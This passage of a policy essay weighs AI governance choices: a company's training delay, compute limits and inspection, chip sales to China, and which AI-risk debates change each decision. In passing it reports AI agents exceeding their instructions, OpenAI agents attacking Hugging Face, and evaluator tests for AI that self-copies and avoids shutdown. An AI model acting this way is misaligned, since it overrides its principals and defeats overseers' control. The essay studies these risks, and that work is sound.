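The model that Anthropic trains after its delay will provide a test. Evaluators could give it and its predecessor the same long tasks and count how often each goes beyond its instructions. If the rate falls sharply, and changes made during the delay explain the fall, further delays would be easier to justify. If the rate stays the same, the company should have moved the staff without delaying training.

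### How anyone could check

Evaluators inside a company can see whether it is keeping its promises, much as bank supervisors do. Punto Informatico reports that six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October with access similar to employees'. Zvi argues that the access falls short of what the companies promised, because they have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and annoying to provide. He also doubts that written risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to game them.

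Rival countries would want much stronger proof. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an agreement that bans training runs above a compute threshold. Governments would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip and let foreign inspectors verify compliance. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett argues that slowing development requires largely the same measures as halting it, because a country that slows down needs to know that its rivals are slowing down too.

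In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose some tools for slowing development: chips that stop after a set number of operations or run only with a valid licence, a global register of chips, and identity checks on buyers. They concede that some of these, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready to use.

The main reason to think a limit could work is that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and only a few factories make them. Better training methods gradually remove this advantage. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips today and training time stays constant. The table shows how long it would be before a much smaller cluster was enough, at three rates in that range.

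| Yearly gain in efficiency | 1,000 chips are enough after | 100 chips are enough after | One chip is enough after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

An agreement that exempted clusters of up to 1,000 chips could therefore fail within about one to four years unless it also slowed research into methods. Inspectors would find it hard to check whether that research had slowed, though interviewing researchers could help while the number of people able to advance the frontier is still fairly small. Those interviews would reveal much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

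Distributed training could weaken the agreement sooner. It spreads one training run across many sites, so a developer might link 100 clusters of 1,000 chips, each cluster small enough to escape monitoring. Governments could respond by limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for the heavy traffic such a run creates. Smuggling makes enforcement harder. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, several times what the largest of these runs would need.

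Checking becomes harder still once a dangerous model exists, because it can run on a few chips. A country can't prove it has deleted every copy of a file that fits on a portable drive. Amodei's waiting period would also be hard to check, because inspectors would have to see what a company's models were working on as well as how large its training runs were. Evaluators inside an American company might be able to see this, but China is unlikely to trust their reports or to admit American evaluators to its own laboratories.

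### Acting before there is proof

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including more efficient algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. He recommends acting early because nobody knows when the point of no return will come. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives another reason not to wait for visible acceleration. In its model, the feedback from AI improving AI can become strong enough to amplify itself before progress looks any faster, and progress can also be rapid without such feedback.

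The reply is that slowing down early has drawbacks that a later slowdown would avoid. If American developers slow down alone, each month they lose shortens a lead over China of perhaps six to eight months. If they slow down in 2027 and no danger appears, voters and companies may refuse to slow down again when the danger could be real. Early regulation could also be badly designed and obstruct progress, as Karnofsky (2024) warned in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, though he added that moving too slowly could mean tolerating high risks. He suggested that companies start with rough commitments and revise them often, an approach much like Anthropic's 14-day trial.

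Governments can also prepare for a slowdown without starting one, by tracking chips and testing inspection methods. In an invented example, p is the chance that today's safety methods will fail on much more capable models unless researchers get more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI risk as a roll of the dice, because the size of the risk depends on what people do. Here p is only the chance that the methods will fail, and the policy choice determines what happens if they do.

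Suppose a slowdown gives up 20 units of benefit and prevents 100 units of harm if the methods would have failed, which has probability p. Slowing now gains 100p − 20 units on average. Preparing gives up 2 units and lets governments slow later if they notice the danger in time, which has probability q. Slowing later would then gain 100 − 20 = 80 units, so preparing gains 80pq − 2 on average.

| Chance of noticing in time (q) | Do nothing if p is | Prepare if p is | Slow now if p is |
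|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | below 3.6% | 3.6% to 41% | above 41% |
| 30% | below 8.3% | 8.3% to 24% | above 24% |
| 0% | below 20% | – | above 20% |

Barnett's argument is mostly about q. If warning signs come late, preparation is worth less and slowing now becomes worthwhile at a lower p. The argument about political support is mostly about the 20 units, a figure that would be higher if a false alarm made later action harder. People who agree on how likely disaster is can still disagree about a slowdown because they disagree about q or about that figure.

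General beliefs about catastrophe matter here because the calculation depends directly on p. The Forecasting Research Institute's final medians were 20% for the worried participants and 0.12% for the sceptics. If these were estimates of p and q were 70%, the first group should prepare and the second should do nothing.

Whether to allow a chip sale depends much less on how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. The sale might shorten China's lag by two or three months, or by almost nothing if the imports replaced Huawei's chips. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely may still oppose the sale out of concern about China's army, while expecting the sale to hold back Huawei may lead someone more worried about catastrophe to support it.

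What a slowdown can achieve also depends on how soon critical capabilities arrive. If they are 15 years away, six weeks of delay now will achieve very little, and governments have time to develop better ways to inspect data centres. If they are two or three years away, governments need to start work on inspection now to have it ready. If they are six months away, an international limit will come too late, and only the leading companies can slow development in time.

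## Which well-known AI risk debates change these decisions

A decision about a slowdown depends much more directly on how likely catastrophe is than a decision about a chip sale does. We can make the same comparison for all eight choices and for the other arguments that dominate public discussion of AI: when human-level AI will arrive, whether current methods can produce it, whether advanced systems would pursue goals of their own, and whether the United States must stay ahead of China.

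To test whether a debate matters to a policy choice, we hold fixed the answers to the empirical questions that the choice directly depends on, switch from one position that informed people defend to the opposite one, and check whether the better option changes. Holding those answers fixed prevents double counting. For example, someone who fears that AI will cause extinction may also assume that it helps novices make pathogens, but a laboratory trial can test that assumption directly, whatever they think about extinction.

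### Opposite positions in the five debates

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) gave the full results of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. The final median probability of extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. Much of the gap concerns AI systems with goals of their own. The median probability that an AI would intentionally wipe out humanity by 2100 was 12% among the worried participants and 0.02% among the sceptics.

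The clearest disagreement about when and how advanced AI will be developed is between "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid progress, and "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that compares AI to electricity and the internet. The two sides set out their differences in a 2025 joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The three AI 2027 forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They also doubt that scaling up language models in a laboratory could produce the AI those forecasts describe, because they think it would have to learn from use in the real world.

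Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) describes two views on China. If AI far better than people at every mental task is close, the first country to build it might gain a permanent advantage. If it isn't, and leading models are becoming interchangeable, a small lead is worth much less.

### Forty combinations

In the table, "yes" means that moving from one position to the other changes which option is better for many plausible values of the hinges. "For some" means that it does so only for people whose estimates are already fairly close to the break-even value.

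| Choice | Probability of extinction | Date of human-level AI | Whether current methods can reach it | Whether AI would pursue its own goals | Whether the US must stay ahead of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a model with biological abilities | For some: a larger possible loss lowers the break-even | No: the model already exists | No: the danger comes from what this model can do | No: the danger is a person using it | No: publishing wins users from China but also gives China the model |
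| Delay a release for cyber defenders | No: ordinary attacks are the main loss | No: the flaws need repair now | No: current methods already produce good hackers | No: a flaw needs repair whoever exploits it | No: a rival's release ends the benefit, whatever its country |
| Ban foreign open-weight models | No: criminals can still download them | No: a backdoor could do harm at either date | No: companies already use these models | No: American models could have the same fault | For some: dependence on a rival looks worse |
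| Use training compute as a filter | No: it doesn't change which models the filter finds | No: legislators can replace the filter later | For some: training compute misses abilities learned in use | No: tests for this come after the filter | No: the filter works the same way whoever leads |
| Set the threshold and duties | For some: a missed model might do far more harm | No: regular reviews can follow the frontier | No: the number depends on the models that exist | No: the attack on Hugging Face already justifies covering unreleased models | No: the duties cost leading developers too little to slow them |
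| Sell advanced chips to China | No: it doesn't show whether an American lead is safer | Yes: Chinese chips may catch up before a late date | Yes: chips are worth less if more compute stops helping | No: such a system is dangerous in either country | Yes: it determines what a month of lead is worth |
| Act against smuggling and rental | No: for the same reason as chip sales | Yes, for the total effort, but not for which route to target | Yes, for the total effort only | No: for the same reason as chip sales | Yes, for the total effort only |
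| Slow frontier development | Yes: it changes the expected gain directly | Yes: a late date leaves time to prepare first | Yes: slowing methods that lead nowhere gains little | Yes: this is a main danger that safety work would reduce | Yes: it determines the cost of a shorter lead |

By this count, 25 of the 40 combinations do not change the decision. All 11 that clearly change it concern chips or a slowdown. The entries are judgements, and those about chips, extinction and current methods are the easiest to dispute.

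### How the size of the loss changes a choice

A general debate matters to a narrow choice mainly by changing how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose a restriction costs c and prevents a share f of a possible loss L. It is worthwhile if the probability that the danger is real exceeds

p* = c / (fL)

In the example of the restriction that costs 10 and halves a harm, raising the harm from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the break-even probability from 2% to 0.2%. This changes the choice only for people whose estimates lie between those two figures. Someone who puts the probability at 1% should now support the restriction, while someone at 5% already supported it and someone at 0.1% should still oppose it.

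The formula also shows when a disagreement about probability changes the decision. If the worried group put the probability of this invented danger at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, the worried group should support the restriction once the harm exceeds 100, and the sceptics once it exceeds about 16,700. Between those values, they should choose differently. Above 16,700, both should support the restriction, even though one estimate is more than 160 times the other. A study participant who accepted a low estimate made a similar point, seeing "no difference in the policy response" between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying.

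For biological models, the relevant disagreement is about people misusing AI. The median estimate of the chance that somebody would use AI to cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.5% in the worried group and 0.03% among the sceptics. These estimates differ 17-fold, while those for an AI intentionally causing extinction differ 600-fold. In the earlier example, a developer should publish if (u − 1)s is below 0.1, where u is the uplift and s is the share of misuse that depends on the release. If another developer's estimate of the harm from a biological attack were 17 times higher, its limit would be about 0.006.

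| Uplift (u) | Share that depends on the release (s) | (u − 1)s | Less worried developer | More worried developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1% | 0.004 | publish | publish |
| 1.4 | 10% | 0.04 | publish | withhold |
| 2.62 | 10% | 0.16 | withhold | withhold |

The debate changes the choice only in the middle row, but a developer has to measure u and s to know which row its model is in.

This way of reasoning can also justify almost any expensive precaution. In the example of 200 models near the compute threshold, full duties for all were better than a short test if a missed model would do more than about $2.2 billion of harm. If we count each death as a loss of only $1 million, killing everyone would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, so full duties would be worthwhile if a missed model had more than a one in 3.6 million chance of killing everyone. Hardly anyone could claim to know that the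 chance is lower than that.

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory from which to calculate its probability. They also argue that a good forecasting record doesn't help much. It would take roughly 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that a perfect forecaster had a better score on a standard measure than one who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. They give restrictions on open models as an example of a policy that needs a better justification, because its burdens are heavy and fall mostly on some groups.

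*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people check who has been right. People can do that for forecasts of AI progress over the next few years, but hardly for forecasts of extinction. Englander, a reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, makes the better point that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that leaving AI unrestricted is right either. A legislator setting a compute threshold can avoid much of this argument by funding a more accurate short test, which would leave fewer dangerous models to argue about, but a legislator deciding on a slowdown has no similar option.

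### Chip sales and the date of human-level AI

Former national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argue in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every confident AI policy rests on hidden assumptions about how the technology will develop. According to Brookings, they would tighten chip controls "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence is achievable and China is racing towards it. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, similarly writes in an issue brief that the case for controls depends on transformative AI arriving within two or three years, while sceptics reply that if it takes ten or more, China will probably make its own chips.

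However, the date matters only in relation to Huawei's growth. In the invented example about Huawei, refusing sales reduced China's yearly chip supply for about two years and five months if Huawei's output then doubled every year, and for more than seven years if it grew by 65% a year. Counting from December 2026, those periods end in spring 2029 and early 2034, when China's yearly supply overtakes what it would have been with sales. China's total stock of chips would take longer to catch up, because chips last for several years. All three of the AI 2027 forecasters' medians come after spring 2029, but two come before early 2034. Two officials who agreed about the date could therefore still disagree about sales, and Huawei's growth is much easier to check than the date.

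Comparing only the earliest and latest dates for human-level AI can also miss dates in between when the best policy is different. The blog post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that chip policy comes too late if human-level AI is near, and that if it is far off, countries will gain more from using AI well than from controlling chip production. After readers objected, its author conceded that export controls probably would matter. They seem most useful if human-level AI arrives late enough for the loss of chips refused today to matter, but before China has replaced them.

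Whether current methods will keep improving is easier to check than the date. Brookings based its case for looser controls on a February 2026 judgement that progress had plateaued. It is still reasonable to argue that a plateau would make chips less valuable, but the evidence for one has looked poor since Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 appeared.

### Three other entries people could dispute

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the most capable AI will have to learn from use in the real world, its abilities will grow after release, and a count of training compute won't measure that growth. That would be a reason to monitor systems in use and rely less on compute as a filter. But dropping the filter because of a prediction about AI decades away would be a mistake. Legislators can check whether compute still separates the leading models from the rest, and change the rule when it no longer does.

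Someone can want America to lead in AI and still oppose banning Chinese models, because a ban would do little to slow Chinese developers. Amodei, for example, wants a longer American lead but opposed a ban. The wish to stay ahead is a stronger reason to keep Chinese models out of electricity networks and other systems where depending on a rival could be very damaging.

The debate about whether AI models have goals is important to decisions about a slowdown, but it is needlessly hard to settle. Whether OpenAI's agents had goals of their own when they attacked Hugging Face depends partly on what "goals" means. Evaluators can avoid that question by counting how often Anthropic's models go beyond their instructions before and after the company's delay, because a fall would matter whether or not the models have goals.

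### What opponents have agreed on

Rosenberg and colleagues expected the two groups to close about 5% of the gap between them from learning whether METR or a similar evaluator had found by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Most of the narrowing would come if no evaluator found this, which would lower the worried group's median estimate from 25% to 22.8%.

That is a small change in belief, but it could reverse a decision. If the evaluator found such abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The break-even in the invented example with a harm of 10,000 is 0.2%, so the sceptic should then switch to supporting the restriction. The worried participants should support it whatever the evaluator finds. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much closer the estimates would come and didn't ask about decisions, so the best question by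 their measure may not be the best one for a government to fund.

The answers to some policy questions would even widen the disagreement between the groups. For the middle pair of participants, it would grow by about 7% on news about whether governments had adopted a package of proposed AI policies, and by about 1.5% on news about a six-month pause. All the worried participants said the policies would reassure them, so learning that governments hadn't adopted the package would alarm them more, while many sceptics would hardly react.

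The study has serious limits as a guide to real choices. It was small, its organisers chose participants who disagreed, and the forecasts are more than three years old. Some answers were also unstable. When the worried participants spent about ten minutes on a question about AI killing growing numbers of people in two separate events, they treated it as one of the most alarming signs. After about an hour on a fuller version, the median participant found it reassuring.

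The joint statement is better evidence about policy, because it names actions that both sides support. It grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where some of the participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. Both sides want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to build up their own technical expertise. They also agree that current AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for rapid, secret improvement in AI. People whose predicted dates differ by decades can therefore support the same audits.

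But these are mostly the less burdensome policies. The Asterisk statement doesn't mention chip exports, compute thresholds, open weights or a pause, so it can't show whether its signatories would agree about them. It is most relevant to the decision about thresholds, where the signatories would probably all support reporting duties but might disagree about who should have to report. They also set out to find common ground, so their agreement may not extend to other people who share their general views.

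*Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society agreed on much about open models at a meeting in April 2024. They accepted marginal risk and marginal benefit as the basis for release decisions, expected open and closed models to coexist, and supported staged or limited access for a small group of models whose dangers might outgrow the available safeguards. They thought the policy debate was now about where to draw the line in specific cases.

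That is useful for the choice about biological models because it gives both sides the same question, though not the answer. Bateman and colleagues left open how to choose the baseline for marginal risk, which matters when small risks accumulate. They also described release decisions as value judgements and listed 17 unresolved questions. In 2024 they saw no compelling evidence that a major company had published an open model it clearly shouldn't have. That judgement doesn't cover GLM-5.3 or other models released since.

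### Whether general views decide what gets considered

One objection to holding the hinges fixed is that it ignores the most important effect of the big debates, which is to determine the options officials discuss and the evidence they believe. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away may never ask how an international limit would work, and someone who expects it next year may dismiss chip sales without looking at Huawei's order book.

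There is good evidence that trust works this way. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, failed to move either side much. In the later study, one of the most informative questions for the worried group was whether well-known AI safety researchers would become less worried, but this question had no informational value for the median sceptic. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether successful forecasters like themselves would change their minds.

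The objection is right about how people behave, but that doesn't mean a government should settle the big debates first. A general view may explain why an official ignored an option without justifying it. The remedy is to have people with opposing views write the list of options. CFG's *AI preparedness* goes some way towards this by selecting 20 policies for Europe that perform well in five futures, including an arms race between America and China and a period of international cooperation. Such a list may leave out a policy that is excellent in one future and harmful in another, so it can't replace a decision about a slowdown or chip sales.

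Distrust of evidence is harder to deal with. It helps if both sides accept a test before anyone sees the results. Nearly all the participants in the adversarial collaboration agreed that finding AI that copies itself and resists shutdown would be a bad sign, although they disagreed enormously about the risk of catastrophe. A company and its critics could agree in advance on the size of a laboratory trial and the level of uplift that would stop a release. If they can't agree on any test, they probably disagree about values or about more than this decision, and whoever has authority will have to decide anyway.

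### How the eight cases compare

Many of the facts that matter more than the big debates are ones that researchers could measure fairly soon.

| Choice | Important unknown | What a year of work could measure | Whose response matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a model with biological abilities | help beyond existing open models | most of it, with a large laboratory trial | rival developers |
| Delay a release for cyber defenders | how fast owners install repairs | most of it, from installation records | rival developers |
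| Ban foreign open-weight models | losses compared with replacements | ordinary failures, but perhaps not a hidden backdoor | Chinese developers and Beijing |
| Use training compute as a filter | how fast small models gain dangerous abilities | an early estimate, from repeated tests | developers seeking cheaper methods |
| Set the threshold and duties | accuracy of the short test, and harm from a missed model | the accuracy, but not the harm | developers just above the line |
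| Sell advanced chips to China | whether imports replace Huawei's chips | much of it, from orders and delivery times | Beijing and Huawei |
| Act against smuggling and rental | size of each route, and how much users replace | part of the rental market, from licence applications | smugglers and renters |
| Slow frontier development | self-acceleration, use of the time, and compliance | some of the first two | rival companies and governments |

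Catch-up lag matters in six of the eight cases. It affects how long a model release adds biological capabilities that aren't already available, how much time is gained by delaying a release over cyber risks, and how soon capable models become small enough to fall below a compute threshold. It also affects the value of chip sales, enforcement and a slowdown. Regular private tests of new open-weight and Chinese models would inform several of these decisions, but one general score wouldn't be enough because a model can be four months behind in writing code and much further behind in biology.

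The other recurring unknown is what people do when a rule blocks their first choice. An attacker may download a different model, a company may switch to a more expensive one, and a Chinese developer may move its work to an American data centre. These responses are hard to study before they happen, but officials can learn about them from a small or temporary version of the policy, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. The licence applications due by February will show how some foreign data centres respond to the rental rule. A developer can similarly offer a model as a closed service first, but that won't show what people would do with the weights.
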